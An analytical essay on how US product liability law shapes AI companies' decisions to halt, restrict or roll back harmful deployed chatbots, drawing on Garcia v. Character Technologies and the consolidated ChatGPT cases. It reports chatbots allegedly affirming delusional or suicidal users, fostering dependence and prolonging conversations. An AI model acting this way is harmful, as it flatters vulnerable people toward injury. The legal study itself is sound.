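# How Product Liability Affects Whether AI Companies Shut Down Unsafe Systems

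## Liability and the decision to halt an AI system

American product liability law lets people claim money from the seller of a defective product that hurt them. It developed around goods such as cars, drugs and bottled drinks, which the seller no longer controls after the sale. Many AI companies, however, run the systems they sell, and can change them or switch them off while people are using them. When such a company learns of a danger, it can act faster and more completely than a carmaker can.

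Suppose a company runs a chatbot with several million users. Eight months after launch, its support staff notice a dozen messages from relatives describing similar cases. Someone in distress talked to the chatbot every night for weeks, the chatbot agreed with whatever the person believed, and the person ended up in hospital. An engineer reads some of the conversations and finds them alarming. Nobody knows whether the chatbot caused any of the illnesses, since some people among several million would have fallen ill anyway. The company can keep the chatbot running while it investigates, warn users, restrict the chatbot (for example, by capping the length of conversations), or halt the behaviour that worries the engineer, even if that means closing the service.

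*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) presents an economic model of this situation. A manufacturer launches a product that everyone believes is safe, then privately receives evidence that it may cause serious harm. The manufacturer can recall the product, pay for a study to determine whether it is harmful, or keep selling it until the answer becomes known. Outsiders can't easily tell which injuries the product caused, because the same injuries also have other causes.

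*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) notes that a firm is most likely to learn how dangerous its product is from the complaints of people it has already harmed. So by the time an AI company considers halting a system, the system has probably caused some harm that no decision can undo, and it would cause more if it kept running.

### What the company could owe

Claims against the company would fall under tort law, which covers compensation for harm caused by wrongful or injurious conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Most tort law is state law that judges developed case by case, so the rules can differ between Ohio and California.

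The most general tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills someone is negligent. The person suing must show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. To sue the chatbot company for negligence, the families would have to argue that a careful developer would have tested for this behaviour or acted on the first few complaints.

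Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it wasn't careless. If a bottle of cola explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass, the bottler pays, however good its inspections were. Under either negligence or strict liability, the usual remedy is compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the injured person's losses. Someone who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may owe $3,000, and a court can add money for losses that are harder to price, such as pain. Many disputes are settled before a court decides them. For instance, a company might pay a family $500,000 to drop its claim, usually without admitting liability.

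In a product liability case, the court also considers what was wrong with the product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) sorts defects into three kinds. The Restatement is a summary of the law that doesn't bind courts, but many follow it on this point. The text appears in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter for law students.

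- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the crack in that one bottle. The nearest thing in a chatbot might be a server that loads a damaged copy of the software, without its safety filter.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan, which every copy shares. A heater with no cut-off switch has one if it catches fire whenever it tips over and a switch would have been feasible at acceptable cost. So, arguably, does a chatbot whose training taught it to agree with people who are losing their grip on reality.
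- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced it. A medicine has one if its label leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug.

Any defect in the hypothetical company's system would mostly be one of design, because all its users talk to the same model. For design defects, "strict" liability is less strict than the name suggests. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) notes. For now, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),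 ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

### Why having to pay should make a company careful

Tort law compensates victims and occasionally punishes, but economists are mostly interested in how it deters harm. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm would.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot company expects 20 users a year to suffer a serious injury, at $400,000 each, for a total of $8 million in harm. A filter that detects users in crisis would cost $3 million a year and cut the injuries to five, or $2 million in harm. If the company must pay for all the harm, it pays $8 million without the filter and $5 million with it, so it installs the filter. If it pays for none of the harm, the filter would add $3 million to its costs and save it nothing. If the filter cost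 $7 million, even a fully liable company would leave it out, and most economists would agree with that choice because the filter would cost more than the $6 million of harm it prevents.

A negligence rule can produce the same result. If a court would treat the filter as reasonable care, the company owes $8 million without the filter and pays only the filter's $3 million cost with it. Viscusi describes both approaches in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) and notes that the weakness of the negligence rule is that somebody has to set the standard of care at the right level.

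The company's choice depends on what it expects to pay, which can be much less than the harm it causes. Suppose only a quarter of the injured users connect their illness with the chatbot, sue and win. The company's expected costs then fall to $2 million without the filter, compared with $3.5 million with it, including the price of the filter. The company therefore leaves the filter out, even though the danger is the same. Anything that changes the share of victims who come forward also changes the company's incentives, and a halt may change that share.

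Companies also have reasons other than liability to be careful. In Daughety and Reinganum's simplest model, buyers can see how safe a product is and pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller takes care even without liability. That incentive fails once the product has been sold and only the seller knows about the danger. Daughety and Reinganum show that a seller in that position gains nothing by disclosing the danger if it faces no liability. A chatbot sold by monthly subscription is a partial exception because users can cancel, but they would need to know about the danger to have that reason to do so.

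On Viscusi's account, liability deters unevenly in practice. His research with Michael Moore found that low levels of liability are associated with more spending on new products, and very high levels with less. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting liability to some 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, the reverse of what simple deterrence would predict. However, that study covered all accidental deaths outside motor vehicles, and the work with Moore measured research and product launches, so neither provides much evidence about a company with a dangerous product already in use.

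### What a company can switch off

From here on, "halt" means any step that stops a deployed AI system from doing something dangerous. The most extreme halt is closing the service. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists less drastic steps a developer can take: blocking particular users, limiting how much the model produces per hour, filtering its outputs, removing a feature, and forbidding high-stakes uses.

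In one hypothetical example, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users find that they can now run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the service open but restores the old limit for everyone except customers in fields like emergency services. It tightens its controls and raises the limit again some months later.

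A provider can also return to an earlier model that it knows to be safe, which is one of several responses listed in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, includes narrower steps such as halting a system in a single country or pausing a rollout.

The chatbot company might be able to switch off the chatbot's memory of past conversations, return to last year's less agreeable model, or shut the chatbot down entirely. It would lose less business with the narrower steps, but to choose the right one it has to know what is going wrong, and it can't learn that from a dozen messages from relatives. The less it understands the problem, the more it has to switch off to be confident of stopping it.

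All of this assumes a hosted system, one that runs on its provider's computers. The developer of such a system can monitor how the model behaves, modify it and cut off access, as Ramakrishnan describes. The provider's changes reach every user without anyone having to return a product for repair.

To recall a car, the carmaker has to find the owner, persuade them to visit a garage and pay for the repair. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) cites *Consumer Reports* figures showing that recalls covered almost 19 million cars in 2002, or one in eleven on American roads. The magazine also estimated that about a third of vehicles subject to recalls were never repaired. These figures are old, and some cars now receive software repairs over the air, but a mechanic still has to replace a faulty brake part.

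The provider of a hosted AI system avoids most of the expense that a carmaker faces in a recall. It is deterred instead by the loss of business, the effect on customers who rely on the system, and the legal consequences of stopping. O'Brien and colleagues list legal risk among the disincentives, along with damage to finances and reputation and the fear that less careful competitors will pull ahead. The law therefore probably matters more in this decision than in a carmaker's, because the practical difficulty of stopping is a much smaller factor.

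A company has the least control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. If the company later finds a flaw, it can take down the download page and publish a better version, but it can't correct the copies people have already downloaded or see what those copies are doing. Ramakrishnan treats the release of such a model as irreversible, and O'Brien and colleagues leave these models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

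### Releasing a system and stopping one

For the maker of an open-weight model, the decision to release is almost the only one that matters. A company with a hosted system decides first whether to release it and later whether to stop it, and liability affects these decisions differently.

Before a company releases an AI system, any harm from its use is still in the future. Heavier liability raises the amount the company expects to pay for injuries, and it can respond by testing longer, redesigning the system or not launching it. Too much liability may keep useful products off the market, as Viscusi argues, but before release it clearly pushes companies toward caution.

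After releasing an AI system, a company may owe money for past harm whether or not it halts the system. Halting avoids the claims that future harm would bring. It may also change how many past victims sue and how well they do in court. Depending on the state, the company may also have a legal duty to warn or recall, which can add to the cost of keeping the system running.

The decisions to design a product safely and to recall it later also affect each other. In Spier's model, a manufacturer that can buy back dangerous products later has less reason to design them safely, since it can catch the worst cases afterwards. The model assumes that buyers can see how much the firm has invested in safety before they pay. Few chatbot users can, so the result may not fully apply to AI companies. Still, the temptation to launch now and fix later is surely stronger when customers don't have to bring the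 product in for repair.

Liability may even discourage a company from gathering the information it needs to decide whether to halt a system. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks. Ben-Shahar similarly concludes that manufacturers in general have a poor incentive to look for evidence that a product is dangerous when they have a poor incentive to act on it.

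Experts disagree about how liability affects a company's decision to halt a system. Viscusi writes that when a firm expects very large liability costs, withdrawing the product often becomes its best course. This fits the common intuition that fear of liability makes companies pull products too early. In Ben-Shahar's model, that fear makes a company keep its product on the market, because victims, lawyers and juries treat a recall as a "confession", and people who would never have sued over past harm now do. The resulting increase in what the company must pay for past harm can be called the announcement effect. Where this effect is large, heavier liability makes the company more reluctant to stop.

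Both could be right about different companies. A firm that halts its system in the second week has little past harm to answer for and much future harm to avoid. After three years and thousands of injuries that nobody has yet traced to the product, a firm may have more past harm to answer for than future harm to avoid. Ben-Shahar's argument is mathematical and doesn't show how often real companies are in that position. The question is when American product liability law gives a company that suspects its AI system of harming people a reason to halt it promptly, when it gives a reason to wait, and whether different rules, such as those in the European Union's new directive, would do better.

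## When an AI system counts as a defectively designed product

Under product liability law, a person who says a chatbot's design injured them has to show that the chatbot is a product and that its design is defective. If they can't show that it is a product, they can still sue for negligence, but then they have to show that the company was careless. For a company deciding whether to halt a system, how courts rule on these points affects how much it is likely to owe and which parts of the system are risky to leave running.

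### Whether software is a product

California's rule of strict product liability dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 case about a home power tool. Judge Roger Traynor wrote that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products, because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the rule was also meant to make manufacturers anticipate dangers and design safer products. Both reasons seem to apply to a chatbot company about as well as to a toolmaker.

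The legal definition of a product is more of an obstacle. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and other intangible things can count if people buy and use them in much the same way as tangible property, but services can't. A program on a disc looks like a product, but a hosted chatbot looks more like a service because the user never receives a copy and the company can change it at any time.

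Judges have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating poisonous wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The court held that product liability covered the book as an object but not the information in it, and suggested that software might be treated differently if it failed to do its intended job. The Dispatch recounts that courts later refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product in a suit over a homicide, because the claim concerned the game's ideas. In more recent cases about the ride-hailing app Lyft and the dating app Grindr, courts separated an app's design from its content and treated the apps as products because the alleged faults were in the design.

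That separation is difficult for a chatbot because its design determines what it says. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, faced this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI is an app on which users talk to artificial characters, some based on fictional figures. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

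In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was deciding only whether to dismiss the claims before trial, so she assumed that Garcia's account of the facts was true. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the central passage, in which she held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". On this approach, a missing age check is a defect in the app, while a character's remark about suicide is an expression within it. She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so the claim could proceed even though words played a part in the death.

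The line between a design fault and an expressed idea is easier to draw in some cases than in others. A company can add an age check without changing what the chatbot says. But if the complaint is that a chatbot agrees with delusional users, the fault appears only in the chatbot's words. A court could treat those words as the result of a design choice (training that rewarded agreement) or as an expressed opinion. If courts counted every harmful sentence as a design fault because some design produced it, the exception for ideas would cover very little.

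Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached trial. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The *Garcia* ruling is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case, and other courts are free to disagree.

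### Judging features one at a time

By contrast, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled in October 2023 that social media platforms weren't products. Young people and their families had claimed in the *Social Media Cases* that the platforms' design harmed them. Kuhl rejected their product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue, and juries have since awarded damages against social media companies.

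A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge handling similar cases in the same state, asked whether each feature the families complained about resembled part of a tangible product or was closer to an idea. Parental controls, for example, do much the same job as a child-proof cap on a medicine bottle. She declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts now take this approach, asking whether a particular feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that software in general is a product.

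Feature-by-feature rulings help a company that can switch off features separately. If a court might treat a chatbot's memory of past conversations as a defective component, the company can reduce its exposure to future claims by disabling the memory while keeping the service open. If courts ruled only on whether the whole chatbot was a product, the company would have less guidance about what to switch off. The European Union's new directive counts software as a product, but in the United States each court still decides whether it is one.

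### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence in *Garcia* was the First Amendment. Courts have often relied on it to reject claims that a song, film or game drove someone to violence or suicide, as a California appeals court did in 1988 in a case about an Ozzy Osbourne song. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*. The free speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

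*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a Bloomberg Government article, reports one free speech defender's argument that creators shouldn't have to fear a jury because a tiny fraction of their audience behaves harmfully. The law professor Mary Anne Franks replied in the same article that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. The "tiny fraction" argument doesn't distinguish chatbots from ordinary goods, since most people who buy a defective heater never have a fire. It is stronger as a warning about the remedy, because if courts make companies pay for rare reactions to lawful conversation, companies may restrict what millions of other users can discuss.

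Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) gives online companies a separate defence, because courts can't treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum. Lawyers expect OpenAI to raise this defence in the ChatGPT cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

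Section 230 immunity fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is itself the publisher of what ChatGPT produces. A company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and it's hard to see how a company that trained the model could escape that description.

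Even for social media, Section 230 doesn't block every claim about design. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and some teenagers believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. After a fatal crash, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the parents could sue over the filter, because their claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted. Gonzalez Rogers similarly held that Section 230 protected the recommendation of children's accounts to adult strangers, but not the lack of effective parental controls.

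### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of claims about an AI system's design is now in San Francisco. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve suits from several California counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, proceeding number 5431. OpenAI supported combining the suits, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also suspended arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a trial judge took over.

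That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question in them. OpenAI argues in its filings that it is a "software based service", as quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a parallel federal case about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role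 won't be halted* (2026).

Five of the first eight California cases concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Two of the dead were 16 and 17, and the others were between 23 and 48. The plaintiffs' lawyers blame five aspects of ChatGPT's design:

- a lasting memory that stores intimate details about the user
- a human-like manner that conveys empathy
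- sycophancy, meaning that it mirrors and affirms whatever the user feels
- a tendency to prolong conversations
- round-the-clock availability, which lets it take the place of other people

OpenAI could change each of these features without closing ChatGPT, but users would lose something with each change. Without memory, they would have to repeat themselves. With a nightly time limit, somebody lonely at three in the morning would have nobody to talk to, which could itself be dangerous. The plaintiffs describe the features as ways of fostering dependence, but many users presumably value them for ordinary reasons, and a court would have to weigh that value against the risk of dependence.

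The plaintiffs have also prepared for the possibility that ChatGPT isn't a product. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT isn't a product, the negligence claims can survive, as negligence claims did against the social media companies.

The lawyers who asked for the cases to be combined noted that all of them involve the same version of ChatGPT. This shared design is the main reason a design claim threatens a company more than a claim about one damaged copy. If a jury finds the design defective in one case, other plaintiffs may be able to hold the company to that finding, although each would still have to prove that the defect caused their own injury. A company considering whether to halt a system will therefore worry about anything that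 helps the first plaintiff prove a defect.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State governments are suing too, mostly under laws other than product liability. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas brought a similar suit that month under its consumer protection laws. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot.

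Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state that relies on them doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design existed, only that the company treated consumers unfairly or misled them. Partly for that reason, these suits put less direct pressure on a company to shut down a system. A company accused of deception can make its advertising more honest and keep running the system as before.

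Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked a court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The state also wants an order barring OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice and parental consent. Such an order would force the company to change how the service operates, regardless of the damages it expected to pay.

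### Two tests of a defective design

Once a court accepts that an AI system is a product, it must distinguish a defective design from a merely imperfect one. American courts use two tests for this, and some states allow both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A kitchen knife passes because everyone expects it to cut. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself probably fails, since few parents would expect that of a homework aid. Plaintiffs favor the test because it requires no evidence about costs or engineering. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that it applies only where everyday experience is enough to judge how safe the product should be. OpenAI could argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model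 should behave over months of conversation.

The consumer expectations test could also become easier for a company to pass as evidence of harm grows. Consumers expect less safety as news reports of a danger accumulate, so a chatbot that would have shocked them in 2024 may surprise them much less in 2027.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". A reasonable alternative design is one that was feasible and would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. The official comments say that the injured person doesn't need to build a prototype. They list factors for the court to weigh, including how likely and serious the harm is, what the alternative would cost, and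 how it would affect the product's usefulness.

In most states the injured person has to prove that an alternative design would have been better on balance. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a plaintiff has only had to show that the design caused the injury, after which the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That could matter a great deal in the San Francisco cases, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how its models behave. It is also a practical reason to fight over whether an AI system counts as a product, since an ordinary negligence claim leaves the burden of proof with the injured person.

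### Weighing a safeguard

Suppose a chatbot company could install a safeguard that detects dangerous conversations, ends them and shows the user a crisis line. Each year, the safeguard would cost $20 million in computing and staff and prevent 130 serious injuries. At $400,000 per injury, that is $52 million in harm prevented. This exceeds the safeguard's cost by $32 million, so a chatbot without it has a design defect under the risk-utility test.

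Now suppose the detector also mistakenly ends two million harmless conversations a year, with novelists working on a murder scene, nurses asking about overdoses, and people who are grieving but in no danger. If each wrongful cut-off costs the user $20 in lost time and usefulness, that adds $40 million, bringing the safeguard's cost to $60 million a year. Since it prevents $52 million of harm, leaving it out is no longer a defect.

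The company may still be liable, because the injured person can propose a more precise safeguard that the company could have built. Suppose the detector ends a conversation only at a very high confidence level. It then prevents 100 injuries, or $40 million of harm, and wrongly ends 500,000 conversations, at a cost of $10 million. Adding the same $20 million running cost brings the total to $30 million, which is less than the harm prevented, so the lack of this safeguard is a defect.

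| | First safeguard, no mistakes | First safeguard, with mistakes | More cautious safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm prevented | $52 million | $52 million | $40 million |
| Running cost | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of wrongful cut-offs | $0 | $40 million | $10 million |
| Net benefit | $32 million | −$8 million | $10 million |
| Is its absence a defect? | Yes | No | Yes |

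Real figures would be much less certain. Nobody can observe an injury that a safeguard would have prevented, and $20 for an interrupted conversation is little more than a guess. Some wrongful cut-offs might also cause injuries, for example if a frightened person takes the sudden ending as a rejection. Under the comments to the *Restatement*, courts should consider the product's overall safety, so an alternative that prevents one injury and causes another of the same kind doesn't count as an improvement. But a jury hears from the family of someone who died and not from the two million people whose conversations went on undisturbed, so it may give too little weight to the burden the safeguard would have placed on them.

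### Closing the service or bringing back the old model

Closing the service would have prevented every injury in the example, but courts are reluctant to accept "do not offer it at all" as an alternative design. The comments to section 2 discuss alcohol, guns and above-ground swimming pools, which many people buy despite their well-known dangers. The comments leave decisions about whether to allow the sale of such products mainly to legislatures and regulators. In 1983 New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a jury to find a swimming pool defective even if no safer design existed, but the state's legislature restricted such claims four years later.

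The comments leave a narrow exception for a design so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would sell it. Their example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure a child. Soft pellets are an obvious alternative if the product is defined as "toy guns", but there is no safer version if it is defined as "toy guns that can hurt people". Even under the second definition, a court can call the gun defective because it is worth so little.

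A similar argument could arise over a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner for teenagers. A plaintiff might describe the product as a chatbot and propose a less seductive one. The company might reply that it sells intimacy, so a less seductive chatbot would be a different product. It would then have to defend the value of an intimate chatbot for teenagers, which is harder than defending chatbots in general. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users is too useful for the exception to cover. For such a system, risk-utility law gives the company a reason to remove a feature or exclude a group of users, but rarely to close the service.

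The previous version of the model is a more promising alternative design. An injured person usually has to persuade a jury that a proposed design would have worked. If the company provided the previous version to millions of people and still offers it to some customers, it can hardly deny that the design is feasible. It probably also has records of how often that version responded badly to users in distress.

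The company can still argue that the old model is worse overall. Suppose bringing it back would prevent $45 million of harm a year, but users would lose $300 million worth of better answers about medicine, law and programming. The old model then isn't a reasonable alternative for the whole service. But the company might be able to use it only for emotionally intense conversations, which would prevent the same $45 million of harm while users lose only $15 million. The plaintiff could instead argue that the company should have kept the new model's abilities and left out the training that made it more agreeable. That claim would be stronger in theory, but the plaintiff would again have to prove that an untried design would have worked.

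Under the comments, the test is whether the alternative design was available when the company sold or distributed the product. A carmaker sells a car once, and a safer brake invented a year later doesn't make the old brake defective. A hosted chatbot has no single date of sale, because the company supplies it again every time somebody opens a conversation. If courts treat each day's service as a new distribution, a company that finds a safer design in March and doesn't use it could be supplying a defective product from then on, even if its existing design was reasonable in February. That reading would give the company a strong reason to act quickly on what it learns, without making the design it used before March defective in hindsight.

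### When a harmful answer is a malfunction

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has argued for a route to liability that doesn't require an alternative design. It rests on an older rule that a court can infer a defect from the failure itself when a product doesn't do what its maker plainly intended. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the owner doesn't have to identify the faulty part or propose a better design. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* contains a version of the rule.

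In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld applied this reasoning to driverless cars. He argued that the manufacturer should be strictly liable for a crash if a programming error made the driving software malfunction. If the software was working properly, he thought liability should depend on whether the system as a whole drives safely enough, since even an excellent driver can't avoid every accident. The manufacturer can investigate this by testing the system before sale.

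The argument extends most naturally to a chatbot whose maker has said how it should behave. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, but the chatbot tells one of them that death would be a relief. The chatbot has plainly failed to do what the company intended, so under the malfunction theory, the user's family wouldn't have to show which safeguard the company should have added.

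Companies can argue that nobody can trace a harmful answer to a design choice. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but training sets the billions of numbers that produce each reply. The same message can also get a harmful answer once and harmless answers the next nine times. National Law Review reports a similar objection in the debate over the ChatGPT cases, that plaintiffs can't tie a chatbot's output to specific programming.

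This is a weak answer to the malfunction theory, which exists for cases where nobody can find the cause. Geistfeld's own distinction between malfunctions and unavoidable errors creates a bigger difficulty. A model that mishandles one crisis in ten thousand may be performing as well as any model could, like the driverless car that can't avoid every accident. To classify the bad answer, a court would need to know how often the system fails and whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to the risk-utility test again.

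The tracing objection is more serious for an ordinary design claim, where the injured person must show that a different design would have prevented the harm. But experts may be able to test this without understanding the model's inner workings. If the company has kept the conversation, they can replay the user's messages to the original model and to the proposed alternative, a hundred times each. If the original encourages self-harm in 40 replays and the alternative in two, a jury would have good evidence that the design made a difference. The evidence would be weaker for a relationship that developed over months, because different answers would have led the user to write different messages, and a replay can't show what the user would then have done.

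## Duties after release: to warn, to recall and to stop supplying

A company can design an AI system carefully, release it, and only then learn that it is dangerous. American law has separate rules about whether the company must then warn users, recall the product or stop selling it. Judges developed these rules mainly in cases about machines that had left the factory years before an accident. The rules don't fit a hosted chatbot well, and the mismatch mostly favours the injured person.

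### Warning users

Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions all hold:

1. The seller knows about a substantial risk of harm from its product, or would know about it if it took reasonable care.
2. It can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk.
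3. It can communicate a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty to warn after a sale is separate from the duty to sell a safe product. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, an insurer's guide for makers of medical devices, explains that a company can be liable for failing to warn even if its product wasn't defective when sold. A prompt warning also doesn't cancel the company's liability for having sold a defective product.

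In the earlier example, a company's support staff received a dozen worrying messages from relatives of its chatbot's users. A dozen cases among several million users may not show a substantial risk, particularly when nobody knows whether the chatbot caused the illnesses. But the duty also covers risks the company should have known about. According to Medmarc, manufacturers don't have to monitor their products constantly, but they can't ignore signs of trouble. Not requiring constant monitoring makes sense for a forklift maker, which can't see into its customers' warehouses. The chatbot company, however, has the conversations on its own servers and could search them for the pattern the relatives describe. Unless its privacy promises prevent such a search, a court might well treat the company as if it knew what the search would have found.

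The company can also identify most of its users, because they have accounts. It may not be able to identify people who use the chatbot without logging in or who reach the model through another company's app, though in the second case it can at least warn the other company. Most users probably don't know that months of nightly conversation might feed a delusion, and they wouldn't learn it from a small-print warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. After a year of newspaper stories about the danger, the company could more plausibly argue that they did know.

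New York courts weigh similar factors under *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), including the number of accidents and the seller's ability to trace the product. *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, a commentary by the law firm Wilson Elser, concludes that courts are more likely to require warnings for a specialised industrial machine than for a product made in the millions. A chatbot doesn't fit either description, because it has millions of users and its provider can trace nearly all of them.

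A banner in the app reaches users the next time they open it, more reliably than a carmaker's letter reaches drivers, but users may not be able to act on it. A warning that the chatbot may reinforce delusions is useful to someone who can recognise a delusion, and the people in most danger often can't. Their relatives could act on the warning, but the company doesn't know who they are. This leaves a gap in section 10. If no warning would work, the third condition isn't met and the section imposes no duty to warn, even though the danger is worse than one that a warning could prevent. Any duty to do more than warn has to come from another rule.

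Sending the warning costs almost nothing, so the main burden falls on the people who read it. Suppose three million users see the warning and 60,000 of them give up a chatbot that was helping them, at a loss of $50 each, or $3 million in total. If a serious injury costs $400,000, the warning has to prevent at least eight injuries to be worthwhile. A warning shown only to people who talk to the chatbot for hours every night would drive away fewer users, so it would have to prevent fewer injuries.

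Many states, but not all, accept a duty of this kind. The defence lawyer Bexis, who surveys the cases on the *Drug & Device Law* blog, cites Kansas and Alaska decisions that accept a duty to warn after sale but not a duty to recall. Federal judges have interpreted Mississippi and Oklahoma law as imposing neither duty.

Illinois also rejects both duties. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), another car had hit a couple's Lincoln from behind, and a wrench in the boot had pierced the fuel tank. The husband, who was driving, died, and his wife was severely burned. Ford had offered police departments a kit to protect the tanks of similar cars but hadn't told ordinary owners about it. The state's Supreme Court threw out a $43 million verdict and declined to create a duty to warn after sale. However, the Illinois rule concerns defects that a manufacturer first discovers after a product has left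 its control, and a hosted chatbot never leaves its provider's control. An Illinois court could therefore require a warning from a chatbot company without overruling *Jablonski*.

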